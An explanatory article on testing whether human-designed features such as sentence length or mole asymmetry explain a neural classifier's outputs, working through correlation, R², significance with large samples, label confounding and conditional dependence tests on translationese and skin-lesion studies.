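# Testing whether human-designed features explain a neural classifier's predictions

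## Hand-crafted features, learned features and three meanings of "explain"

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or photographs of moles into melanoma and harmless. Most of the best classifiers for text and images are neural networks, and nobody can tell why a network gives a particular answer just by inspecting it. One approach is to test whether quantities people already understand, such as the length of a text's sentences or the symmetry of a mole, account for the network's predictions. Researchers have tried this on translated texts, tumour slides and police mug shots. The test needs little beyond ordinary statistics, but its results are easy to overinterpret, because "these features explain the network" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

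### Features people define and features a network learns

A hand-crafted feature is a quantity that people define and compute from an input. *LFTK* (Lee and Lee, 2023), which describes a software toolkit for computing such features from text, defines one as a single number produced by a uniquely identifiable method. Examples include the average number of words per sentence and the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. In an image of a mole, the feature might be the irregularity of the mole's border.

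Lee and Lee point out that two research groups can implement the same feature, such as "average words per sentence", differently. The features also overlap, since 155 of the 220 in the toolkit are simple arithmetic combinations of the other 65. As a result, many rise and fall together, which statisticians call collinearity. This makes it hard to say which feature matters.

A classical model takes hand-crafted features as its input. The easiest to follow is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose such a model sorts texts into "hard" and "easy" reading:

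z = −9 + 0.1 × (words per sentence) + 1.5 × (letters per word)

A text with 25 words per sentence and 5 letters per word gets z = 1, which the squashing function turns into a probability of 0.73 that the text is hard. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the true labels as closely as possible. An example's true label is its correct class, which here might be a teacher's judgment, coded 1 for hard and 0 for easy.

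Anyone can inspect the finished model's weights and see that one extra letter per word counts for as much as fifteen extra words per sentence. *Explainable Moral Values* (2024) likewise lists the features with the largest weights in a model that classifies the moral values in a text. A linear support vector machine also computes a weighted sum, but uses the weights that leave the widest gap between the classes. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features.

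A neural classifier starts from the raw input, such as pixels or pieces of words. Each of its layers computes many weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights in all the layers together, and the numbers that come out just before the final step are the learned features. In the image classifiers that *VisionLogic* (2025) analyses, the final step computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of the learned features, much as in logistic regression. If two learned features have the values 2 and 0.5, and their weights are 1.5 and −2, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. Unlike hand-crafted features, these two were not chosen by a person, and they may have no name.

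This freedom is the usual explanation for the networks' accuracy, since training can keep any pattern that helps, including those nobody thought to put on a list of hand-crafted features. In Pylypenko, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues' *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification* (2021), the best network beat a support vector machine with hand-crafted features by about 20 percentage points at telling translated from original text. On skin lesions, *Minimizing false negative rate in melanoma detection* (2021) likewise got its best results from a network that took in the whole image, though border irregularity and colour asymmetry were more useful to the human expert for understanding the reasons for a classification. The advantage depends on having a good network, which many less-studied languages lack. Lee and Lee think hand-crafted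 features remain a useful resource for those languages.

The same freedom makes the network hard to read. Ludwig and Mullainathan observe in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024) that a modern network can have tens of millions of parameters. These attach to things like single pixels, so nobody can go through them the way one goes through regression coefficients. Lee and Lee compare the two kinds of feature for one short passage. The hand-crafted list has entries such as 2.462 syllables per word and 23 nouns, while the learned list is a row of unlabelled decimals. Scoring each pixel or word piece for its importance is of limited help because, as Jin, Havaldar and colleagues argue in *The FIX Benchmark* (2024), people understand images and documents in larger units, such as organs for a surgeon.

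### Scores, correlation and R²

The number a network gives for a class is its output score, and it comes in two forms. The logit is the raw sum and can take any value. The probability follows from it. With two classes and a single logit z,

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

so a logit of 2 becomes a probability of 0.88 and a logit of 0 becomes 0.5. The conversion compresses the extremes: going from 2 to 4 on the logit scale moves the probability only from 0.88 to 0.98. The output score and the true label are different things. A network can give a text a probability of 0.88 of being hard when its true label is 0.

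Now take five texts and a network that scores them for difficulty.

| Text | Words per sentence | Network's probability of "hard" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 |
| B | 15 | 0.4 |
| C | 20 | 0.3 |
| D | 25 | 0.9 |
| E | 30 | 0.7 |

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate it, we multiply each text's difference from the average sentence length by its difference from the average score, then add the products to get 7.5. Dividing by √(250 × 0.34), a term for the spread of both columns, gives a correlation of 0.81.

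Linear regression finds the line itself, the one with the smallest total squared error. Here it is

predicted score = −0.1 + 0.03 × (words per sentence)

so each extra word per sentence goes with a score 0.03 higher. The line misses in places. For text D it predicts 0.65, and the network gave 0.9. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. The squared errors around the line add up to 0.115, and the squared distances of the scores from their own average add up to 0.34, so R² = 1 − 0.115/0.34 = 0.66. With a single feature, R² is just the square of the correlation.

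Five texts could show a correlation this strong by chance, and the p-value helps assess that possibility. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016), from the American Statistical Association, defines it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here the model is that sentence length and score are unrelated, so all 120 ways of assigning the five scores to the five texts are equally likely. In 18 of them the correlation is at least as strong as 0.81, positive or negative, so p = 18/120 = 0.15. Researchers commonly require a p-value below 0.05 to call a result statistically significant. A small p-value does not mean that the relation is strong, though. Across 10,000 texts, a correlation of 0.05 has a p-value below one in a million but an R² of only 0.25%.

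Rank correlation compares two orderings and ignores the sizes behind them. Suppose five features take ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by their importance for a network, and the same features take ranks 3, 1, 2, 5, 4 by their importance for a classical model. Spearman's ρ, the usual version, squares the difference in rank for each feature and adds up the squares, which gives 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. With n features,

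ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

### Three claims in one word

If sentence length "explains 66% of the variance" in a network's scores, then the two are associated over the texts tested. R² measures only this association, and the statistical term "explains" suggests more than that.

A stronger claim is that the features suffice to reproduce the outputs, so that someone given only the feature values of a new text could work out roughly what score the network will give it. This claim is about the whole set of features, and it can fail badly even when every feature correlates significantly with the scores. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) found that known clinical features, such as tumour grade and spread to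 the lymph nodes, jointly accounted for only 18% of the variance in a network's risk scores, even though some of those features were clearly associated with the scores.

Explaining a prediction can also mean showing that the network uses the feature, so that changing the feature changes the output. This is what most people have in mind when they ask for an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it a causal feature effect.

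A household thermostat shows how much these meanings of "explain" can differ. It switches the boiler on when the room gets cold. The number of people walking past the house in coats will correlate strongly with whether the boiler is on, and may even predict it well enough to count as sufficient. But the thermostat doesn't detect coats, so handing them out in July would not turn the boiler on. The correlation exists only because cold weather both cools the room and leads people to wear coats.

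A feature can correlate with a classifier's output only because both are related to the true label. This is label confounding, and it can affect any correlation between a feature and an accurate network's outputs. For example, hard texts tend to have both long sentences and rare words, so an accurate network that responds only to rare words will still give higher difficulty scores to texts with long sentences. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler built a small network that could detect only one pattern in an image, then tested seven patterns that were all associated with the same class. Each of the seven, taken alone, had an R² above 0.97 with the output, although the network used only one of them.

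A network can also use a feature that doesn't correlate with its output. For example, a network that flags uncomfortable rooms might give a score of 0.9 at 10 degrees, 0.1 at 20 degrees and 0.9 at 30 degrees. It uses temperature, but the correlation between temperature and score is zero because correlation measures only straight-line relations. A network can also use sentence length along with a hundred other features, in which case sentence length affects the prediction but is far from enough to determine it.

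Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place the first and third claims on different rungs of a "causal ladder", a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lower rung concerns whether A correlates with B, and the next concerns whether changing A changes B. Evidence from the lower rung is not enough to support a claim on the higher one, and Joshi and colleagues think interpretability researchers often make this mistake. Newer tools do not necessarily avoid it. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, most methods that split a single prediction into contributions from each feature also compute associations, and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a paper on features inside language models, calls explanations that nobody has yet tested by intervention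 "candidates rather than findings".

### The test and the reasons for running it

The usual test has two parts. Researchers first run the network on a set of inputs and regress its output scores on the hand-crafted features, one at a time or all together. They then rank the features by importance for the network and for a classical model trained on those features, and compute the rank correlation between the two lists. Pylypenko and colleagues did both, but added that only further experiments could verify that the networks "actually use" anything like these features.

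One reason to do this is to check a network against what experts know. *Integrating artificial intelligence (AI) into colorectal cancer reporting* describes a network that predicted patients' outcomes better than standard variables did, although nobody knew what biology its predictions reflected. A pathologist might reasonably want to know whether such a network's scores at least rise with textbook warning signs. Jin and colleagues report that surgeons worry blind trust in a model's predictions will lead to worse outcomes for patients.

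Other researchers test features that the network should ignore, and hope to find no relation to its predictions. The standard comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's body language. Medical imaging has many modern examples. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the cues that have influenced networks, and *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* cites COVID-19 detectors that relied on text markers and artefacts at the image border. Sometimes researchers introduce the cue themselves. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, the routine step of removing the skull from brain scans steered a network towards cues that the processing had created. Correlation alone is weak evidence that a network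 uses such a cue. If one hospital treats sicker patients, any accurate network's scores will correlate with the hospital, whether or not the network uses hospital identifiers.

The third reason is to learn something new about the task, in which case a low R² is the promising result. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict from a mug shot whether a judge would jail the defendant. Age, gender, race, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists had already proposed explained 22.3% of the variation in its predictions. The rest could reflect new features, or familiar ones combined in ways a linear regression misses. That possibility justified a search, which found two candidates that were new even to people working in criminal justice: how well-groomed the defendant looked and how heavy the face was.

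A study can also serve the first and third purposes at once. Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, compared a network's risk scores with the pathology of more than 4,000 patients. The scores rose with established risk factors such as lymph node metastasis. They were also higher where tumour cells touched fat tissue, a feature that routine scoring does not record. Wulczyn and colleagues had identified a similar pattern in a different network's scores five years earlier.

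## Regressing the network's outputs on one feature at a time

The first half of the test fits a separate linear regression for each hand-crafted feature, using it to predict the network's output score. One of the clearest early examples is Pylypenko and colleagues' study of translationese, the systematic ways in which translated text differs from text originally written in the same language. Linguists had long proposed features that might identify a translation, such as shorter words or traces of the source language's grammar. So when neural networks turned out to be far better at spotting translations, researchers already had a list of features to test them against.

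### The translationese experiment

The texts came from the proceedings of the European Parliament, in paragraphs averaging about 80 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Some of the Parliament's translations may have passed through a third language, so the researchers kept only those they knew to be direct. They ran the regressions on a dataset that mixes German, English and Spanish. Half of its paragraphs are originals, and the other half are translations, divided equally among the six translation directions. The researchers used about 89,000 paragraphs for training and 19,000 for testing.

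For each paragraph they computed 108 hand-crafted features in five groups:

- Three surface features: average word length, syllable ratio and paragraph length.
- Two lexical features: the type-token ratio and lexical density, which is the share of content words such as nouns and verbs.
- Eighteen part-of-speech ratios, such as the share of adverbs, determiners ("the", "a") or adpositions ("in", "of").
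- Sixty language-model features, which measure how predictable the paragraph is.
- Twenty-five frequency features, which record how many of the paragraph's words and word sequences are common, rare or absent in the training data.

The sixty features come from simple language models, which count how often each word follows the words before it and use the counts to give any paragraph a probability. The log probability adds up over the words, so it depends heavily on length. If every word has a probability of 1/50, a paragraph of 80 words has a log probability of about −313 and one of 160 words about −626. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging. It is 50 for both paragraphs, as if each word were drawn from 50 equally likely options. The researchers built such models for words and for part-of-speech tags, forwards and backwards, with sequences of one to five items. Each of these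 20 models supplied a log probability and two versions of the perplexity.

The classical model was a linear support vector machine (SVM) trained on these features. The researchers compared it with several networks and ran the regressions on three of them. The LSTM, a network that reads a text one token at a time, had 132,000 core parameters. A simplified version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had only 768. BERT, a full-size transformer already trained on a large amount of text in many languages, had 85 million.

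The SVM was right on 58.9% of the test paragraphs, where guessing would get 50%. The LSTM reached 84.4%, the simplified transformer 84.5% and BERT 89.6%.

### One regression per feature

For each network and each feature j, the researchers then fitted the line

y = w_j × x_j + b_j

Here x_j is the value of the feature in a paragraph and y is the network's probability that the paragraph is a translation. They first rescaled every feature so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1. The slope w_j is therefore the difference in predicted probability between the paragraph with the least of the feature and the one with the most. They then ran the same regressions with the true labels (1 for translated, 0 for original) in place of the network's probabilities. With three networks and one set of labels, there were 432 regressions in total.

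A feature counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.001. The charts in *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches* also show the ten highest R² values for each set of outputs.

| Outputs | Significant features, out of 108 | Highest R² | Feature with the highest R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 60 | 0.0110 | Share of determiners |
| Simplified transformer | 38 | 0.0140 | Share of adverbs |
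| BERT | 56 | 0.0096 | Shares of determiners and adpositions (tied) |
| True labels | 55 | 0.0085 | Share of determiners |

About half of the features are significantly related to BERT's outputs, but the best of them explains less than 1% of the variance.

Pylypenko and colleagues also ranked the features by R². The rankings were largely similar across the three networks, with rank correlations of at least 0.76, and they correlated with the ranking for the true labels at 0.75 or more. Most of the leading features were part-of-speech ratios or perplexities of part-of-speech sequences, which linguists associate with the influence of the source language's grammar. The SVM's ranking, based on the size of its weights, was very different, with a rank correlation of at most 0.23 with the networks' rankings. Paragraph length came first, followed mostly by log probabilities. The researchers suggested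 that the gap in accuracy might be related to this difference. Weights and R² also measure different things, so the two rankings could differ even for the same model.

Another reason to be careful with that 0.23 is that the SVM's weights reflect what mattered to a model that barely worked on English or Spanish alone. When the researchers tested the same SVM on English-only and Spanish-only paragraphs, its accuracy was between 50.0% and 51.3%.

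The researchers found that many of the features significantly predict the networks' outputs, but wrote that R² was too low to conclude that these features explain what the networks had learned. They added that their method ignores interactions between features. The method also uses only the networks' inputs and outputs. The follow-up paper, *Explaining Translationese* (Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2022), describes it as treating the network as a black box and looks inside BERT instead.

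### What significance means with 19,000 paragraphs

Fifty-six significant features out of 108, at the strict level of 0.001, sounds like a lot of evidence. Most of it comes from the size of the test set. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the usual formula for testing a correlation r across n examples:

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

The p-value depends on t, which grows with the square root of n even if r stays the same. With 19,000 paragraphs, p drops below 0.001 once t exceeds 3.29, which takes a correlation of only 0.024, or an R² of about 0.0006. If a feature were present in half of the paragraphs and had this correlation with the true label, someone who guessed the label from that feature alone would be right only 51.2% of the time.

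| Examples in the test set | Correlation needed for p < 0.001 | R² needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| 19,000 | 0.024 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |

If the researchers had tested the same networks on 1,000 paragraphs and found exactly the same correlations, the number of significant features would have fallen from 60 to 1 for the LSTM, from 38 to 1 for the simplified transformer and from 56 to 0 for BERT.

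Statisticians have long pointed out that hardly any two quantities have a correlation of exactly zero, and that any nonzero correlation becomes statistically significant with enough data. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a paper on a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, quotes Jacob Cohen's remark that the null hypothesis, taken literally, is always false in the real world.

The problem gets worse when some of the correlations are confounded. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, simulated an outcome and ten predictors. Two predictors had meaningful effects, two had trivial ones, two had no effect but shared a hidden cause with the outcome, and four were unrelated to it. With 1,000 observations, only the strongest true effects were consistently highly significant. With a million, the trivial and confounded predictors were nearly as significant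 as the meaningful ones. Features that correlate with a network's outputs only through the true label are confounded in the same way.

Large test sets are still useful. *Meaningful Associations Redux* discusses a study of adolescent brain development that is so large that even a correlation of about 0.04 is almost certain to be significant. It doesn't treat this as a drawback, since the same sample size gives a precise estimate of how strong the relation is. Similarly, the 19,000 paragraphs in the translationese study give a fairly precise estimate of how much variance each feature accounts for, which is about 1% at most.

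The formula also assumes that the paragraphs are independent. Parliamentary paragraphs probably are not, because several can come from the same speech and share a speaker, translator and topic. Krishnamachari calls the mistake of counting related observations as separate "pseudoreplication", and recommends working with the units that really are independent, which here might be speeches. If the 19,000 paragraphs held only as much information as 5,000 independent ones, the correlation needed for p < 0.001 would roughly double to 0.047. That correlation is still tiny, but some of the weaker features would drop off the list.

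### The true labels give almost the same list

Pylypenko and colleagues measured how much each network's list of significant features overlaps with the list for the true labels. They used the F1 score, which here is twice the number of shared features divided by the combined length of the two lists. BERT's score was 0.99.

The F1 of 0.99 determines the overlap exactly. BERT's list has 56 features and the true labels' list has 55. If they share 55, F1 is 110/111 = 0.99, but if they share 54, it is 108/111 = 0.97. So every feature that was significant for the true labels was also significant for BERT, which had one more. According to the paper's appendix, the extra feature is the share of subordinating conjunctions, such as "because" and "although".

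A program could classify each paragraph without reading it, by looking up in the Parliament's records whether it is a translation and outputting 1 or 0. Its per-feature regressions would be identical to those for the true labels, with 55 significant features, the same R² values and the same ranking, even though it uses none of the features. BERT's list of significant features is nearly the same, so it cannot show that BERT works any differently from this program. The researchers themselves called the overlap expected, because accurate networks give probabilities close to the true labels.

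The overlap is smaller for the other two networks, with F1 scores of 0.89 for the LSTM and 0.75 for the simplified transformer. By the same arithmetic, the LSTM shared 51 features, added 9 and missed 4, while the simplified transformer shared 35, added 3 and missed 20. Although the two networks are almost equally accurate, all 20 log probabilities were significant for the LSTM and none were for the simplified transformer. Paragraph length was also significant only for the LSTM. Most likely, the LSTM's scores vary with length and the simplified transformer's hardly do, in which case the 20 log probability results mostly reflect this one difference.

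The list contains even closer duplicates. A language model that scores each item separately ignores order, so its perplexity is the same forwards and backwards. The two versions have the same R² in the charts for BERT, the LSTM and the simplified transformer. Adding more variants of perplexity could therefore raise the count of significant features.

However, the true label may not fully explain these R² values. If a feature were related to the outputs only through the label, its R² with the outputs could not be higher than its R² with the label, apart from sampling error. The share of adverbs has an R² of 0.0140 with the simplified transformer's outputs and 0.0074 with the labels. So these outputs probably vary with adverbs, or with something that accompanies them, even among paragraphs with the same label. A conditional dependence test checks this directly.

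### Why R² was likely to be low

The SVM's accuracy already suggested that no single feature would be very predictive on this dataset, so a low R² doesn't necessarily mean that the networks learned something largely unrelated to the traditional features.

To see this, code translations as +1 and originals as −1, and do the same for the SVM's decisions. If both are evenly split, both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so their correlation is just the average of their products. The product is +1 when the SVM is right and −1 when it is wrong. With an accuracy of 58.9%,

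correlation = 0.589 − 0.411 = 0.178

and its square is 0.032. All 108 features together, as the SVM combined them, accounted for roughly 3% of the variance in the true labels. For BERT's own decisions the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.79, so its outputs follow the labels fairly closely. Features that do so poorly at predicting the labels were unlikely to do much better at predicting outputs that resemble them. Against that 3%, an R² of 0.0096 for one feature is not even a bad result.

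This is a rough guide, not a bound. The SVM's predictions may not have been evenly split. Turning its scores into yes-or-no decisions also loses information. If the scores were normally distributed within each class, an accuracy of 58.9% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.22 and almost 5% of the variance. The SVM may also not have used the features as well as possible. Finally, a network's outputs can be related to a feature in ways the labels are not, as with the adverbs.

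Mixing three languages probably lowered the figure as well. On datasets with a single language, the SVM's accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.2%. The highest accuracy, on German paragraphs of which half were translated from Spanish, corresponds to a correlation of 0.52 and 27% of the variance. The drop may be partly because many features differ between languages whether or not the text is a translation. For instance, German words are longer than English ones. Each language contributes as many translations as originals, so these differences don't help predict the label and only add noise. If half of a feature's variance comes from differences between languages, and its relation to the label is the same within each language, mixing the languages cuts its R² in half. Pylypenko and colleagues ran their regressions on the dataset where the SVM did worst, so regressions within each language might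 have found considerably higher values.

Adding up the individual R² values would also be wrong. The ten highest for the true labels sum to 0.070, more than twice the 0.03 that the SVM's accuracy suggests for all 108 features. Most of those ten are perplexities of part-of-speech sequences and explain largely the same variance. Only a regression on all the features at once can show how much variance they explain together.

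### Probabilities, scales and curves

Anyone who runs per-feature regressions has to make several choices, some of which affect the results more than others.

The output score can be a probability or a logit. An accurate network gives many probabilities close to 0 or 1, so regressing them on a feature is similar to regressing the network's yes-or-no decisions or, if the network is very accurate, the true labels. Logits preserve the differences among confident predictions that probabilities compress, but a few extreme logits can dominate the fit.

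The choice between probabilities and logits can change the result. For the five texts scored for difficulty earlier, the R² of sentence length is 0.66 with probabilities and 0.60 with logits. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8 either way, because the conversion doesn't change the order of the texts. Logits seem better for questions about what the network computes, and probabilities for questions about the scores that users see, but reporting both takes almost no extra work.

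Multiplying a feature by a constant changes the slope but not R² or the p-value, so scaling matters when someone compares slopes. In the same five texts, sentence length ranges over 20 words, and each extra word per sentence adds 0.03 to the predicted probability. If sentence length is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the slope becomes 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. If one text with very long sentences stretched the range to 100 words and the line stayed the same, the rescaled slope would be 3.0. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around the average, is less sensitive to a single extreme value. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) rescales the outcome this way too, because the reward that language models received in training varied about three times as much in one environment as in another. With only one feature, and both the feature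 and the outcome divided by their standard deviations, the slope equals the correlation.

A straight line can miss a relation entirely, as it does for the network that flags both cold and hot rooms as uncomfortable. If the network's scores at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 degrees are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, adding the square of the temperature raises R² from zero to 0.92. Rank correlation would also miss this relation, because it detects curved relations only if they keep rising or keep falling. Krishnamachari advises plotting the data first, then the errors around the fitted line, where a U-shape suggests a missing squared term. With 108 features and thousands of paragraphs, a practical version is to sort the paragraphs by each feature into ten equal groups and compare the network's average score in each group.

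### Many tests, margins of error and new data

If none of the 108 features were related to the outputs, about five would still be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/108 ≈ 0.0005. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features declared significant. Pylypenko and colleagues applied neither, but at their threshold of 0.001, only 0.1 features on average would be significant by chance. Bonferroni would have raised the correlation needed for significance from 0.024 to 0.025. Chance was not the main problem here, and Yoo and Ioannidis warn that trivial and spurious effects often survive such corrections in very large datasets.

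Corrections matter more in smaller samples. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three large language models mark psychology assignments from three British universities. They then computed rank correlations between the marks and 33 features of the writing for 608 assignments. They used Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/33, the next with 0.05/32 and so on, and stops at the first failure. At that sample size a feature needed a correlation of about 0.12 or 0.13 to pass, which is roughly the correlation of the best feature in the translationese study. After correction, the models' combined marks correlated significantly with 20 features and the human marks with 5.

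A count is more informative here because both numbers come from the same assignments and method. However, Corsi and colleagues point out that averaging the marks of three models removes some of their individual errors, which strengthens any correlation with the features. When they regressed each model's marks separately on a condensed set of the features, the relation was weaker than for the combined marks but still clearly stronger than for the human marks.

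A margin of error for R² is more useful than a p-value. Under the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for BERT's best feature runs from 0.7% to 1.3% of the variance. With 100 paragraphs and the same estimate, it would run from zero to 8%. *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings*, a study of how brain damage relates to lost abilities, found considerable uncertainty in R² even with 360 patients. The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. It draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed, and recomputes R². After 10,000 repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If paragraphs from the same speech are related, the bootstrap should draw whole speeches.

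Confidence intervals also show how reliable a ranking of features is. The interval for BERT's best feature includes the estimates for most of the other features in its top ten, so the order within that group is far from certain. To test whether one feature outranks another, researchers should compute the difference between their R² values in each bootstrap sample.

Standard errors can also guard against reading too much into a missing relation. Corsi and colleagues found that sentence complexity predicted the models' marks (slope 0.34, standard error 0.08) but not the human marks (slope 0.01, standard error 0.17). They rightly describe the weight in human marking as not detectable. The 95% interval for the human slope runs from about −0.32 to 0.34, so humans may reward complex sentences as much as the models do.

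The regression should use examples that the network didn't see in training. A large network can memorise its training labels, and its outputs on those examples would then be little more than copies of the labels. Pylypenko and colleagues avoided this by using the test set. Fitting the line on some of the test examples and calculating R² on the rest makes almost no difference with one feature and 19,000 paragraphs, but it matters with 100. If the same 100 paragraphs are used for both steps, a feature unrelated to the outputs gets an R² of 1% on average, as much as BERT's best feature. The best of 108 such features would typically reach about 7% if they were independent, but its R² on fresh examples would be around zero.

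Testing on new examples from the same source doesn't show whether the result holds elsewhere. Corsi and colleagues repeated their correlations within each university. Of the 33 features, 29 were more strongly related to the models' combined marks than to the human marks at Manchester Metropolitan University, compared with 27 at Cambridge and only 14 at Nottingham.

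## Separating a feature's influence from the true label

Label confounding can produce a sizeable correlation between a feature and the outputs of a network that doesn't use it. Suppose that half of 4,000 texts are hard and half are easy. Long sentences occur in 65% of the hard texts and 35% of the easy ones, so their presence has a correlation of 0.3 with the true label. A network classifies the texts using only rare words. It gets 95% of each class right, so its decisions have a correlation of 0.9 with the label, and its mistakes are unrelated to sentence length.

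| True label | Sentences | Texts | Texts the network calls hard | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Long | 1,300 | 1,235 | 95% |
| Hard | Short | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| Easy | Long | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| Easy | Short | 1,300 | 65 | 5% |

The network classifies 1,270 of the 2,000 texts with long sentences as hard (63.5%), but only 730 of the 2,000 texts with short ones (36.5%). Sentence length and the network's predictions each split the texts evenly, so their correlation equals the difference between these proportions, 0.27. The R² is 7%, about five times that of the best feature in the translationese study, and the p-value is tiny. Yet the network classifies 95% of the texts that are actually hard as hard, and 5% of the easy ones, regardless of sentence length, so the correlation within each class is zero.

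With two classes, and no link between feature and output except the label,

r(feature, output) = r(feature, label) × r(output, label) = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

Any difference from this product needs another explanation. The partial correlation given the label measures what is left:

partial correlation = [r(feature, output) − r(feature, label) × r(output, label)] / √[(1 − r(feature, label)²) × (1 − r(output, label)²)]

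If the correlation between sentence length and the network's decisions had been 0.35 instead of 0.27, the partial correlation would be 0.08/0.416 = 0.19.

The formula gives a rough answer for adverbs in the translationese study. The share of adverbs correlates at 0.118 with the simplified transformer's outputs and at 0.086 with the labels. The network's accuracy suggests that its outputs correlate with the labels at about 0.69. If so, the label accounts for 0.086 × 0.69 = 0.059, half of the 0.118. The partial correlation is about 0.08, which is easily significant with 19,000 paragraphs. For determiners and BERT, it is about 0.04. So even BERT's outputs probably depend slightly on the features in ways the labels don't explain, although nearly the same features were significant for its outputs as for the labels.

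### A causal graph with one uncertain arrow

*Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2019) turned this idea into a general method, and their 2020 paper developed it further. The method represents machine learning as a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that A helps determine B. Arrows run from the true label to the features of each example, because melanomas look different from harmless moles. The label also shapes the training set, which determines the network's weights. The weights and some features of the example determine the output. Only the arrow from the feature under test to the output is uncertain.

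To find out whether that arrow exists, Reimers and colleagues use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, which says that if two quantities are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or something else causes both. The output can't cause the feature, because the network computes the output afterwards. In the graph, only the true label can cause both, and comparing examples that share a label removes its influence. If the feature and output are still dependent, the feature must influence the output.

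The test needs only the feature values, the outputs and the true labels, so it works on networks whose weights are secret. It also works for features such as symmetry, which heat maps of important pixels can't show because symmetry isn't located in any one part of an image.

The researchers first tried it on the small network mentioned earlier, whose output correlated almost perfectly with seven patterns although it used only one. Its task was to tell images of a box from images of a cross, both with a little random noise in every pixel. The seven patterns occur in every box and in no cross, and the network's single filter of 3 × 2 pixels showed which one it used. Given the label, only that pattern still correlated significantly with the output, with a p-value that rounds to 0.000, while the p-values for the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98. The noise probably made this possible, because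 even among boxes, the output varies slightly with the brightness of the pixels the filter responds to.

The same paper tested a network that recognises 80 kinds of object in everyday photographs from the MS COCO dataset. The area the object covers passed the test for 73 of the 80 kinds. The object's vertical position passed for 51 and its horizontal position for 10, although ideally neither would matter. The network's training included random mirror flips, which may be why horizontal position mattered less.

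### Skin-lesion networks and the ABCD rule

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (2021), Reimers, Penzel and colleagues applied the method to a medical question. Dermatologists use the ABCD rule to tell melanomas from harmless moles. They score a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under a skin microscope), combine the scores and compare the total with a threshold. The researchers computed a version of each feature:

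- Asymmetry is the number of perpendicular axes (0, 1 or 2) about which the lesion is almost symmetric. A program tries axes at every whole degree and flips the lesion over each one. It then divides the area where the lesion and its flipped copy overlap by the total area they cover, and counts anything above 0.9 as symmetric. A lesion of 100 pixels needs an overlap of at least 95, since 95/105 = 0.905.
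- For the border, the program computes 4π × area / perimeter². This is 1 for a circle, 0.79 for a square and lower for ragged outlines. Dermatologists score something different: they divide the border into eight segments and count those that end abruptly.
- Colour is the number of colours present out of white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey and black. The program counts a colour if it finds even one pixel in the right range.
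- Dermoscopic structures are the number of structures present out of five, including streaks, globules and pigment networks. The researchers took these from an existing set of 2,594 labelled images.

Reimers and colleagues tested 23 output scores. Nine are for melanoma and six are for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, all from one award-winning network design. These networks' reported accuracies on melanoma are 84% to 87%. The other eight scores come from a group of networks that together sort lesions into eight classes. The 23 scores are not independent evidence. The nine for melanoma, for example, come from three network architectures, each with three ways of combining the predictions for altered copies of an image.

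For every feature and output, the researchers ran three tests with a significance threshold of 0.01:

- Partial correlation subtracts the class average from each feature value and each output, and computes R² between the remainders. To get a p-value, the researchers shuffled the values 1,000 times and recomputed R² each time. This test detects only straight-line relations.
- The fast conditional independence test (FCIT) checks whether a decision tree predicts the output better when it has the feature as well as the label. It can detect curved relations.
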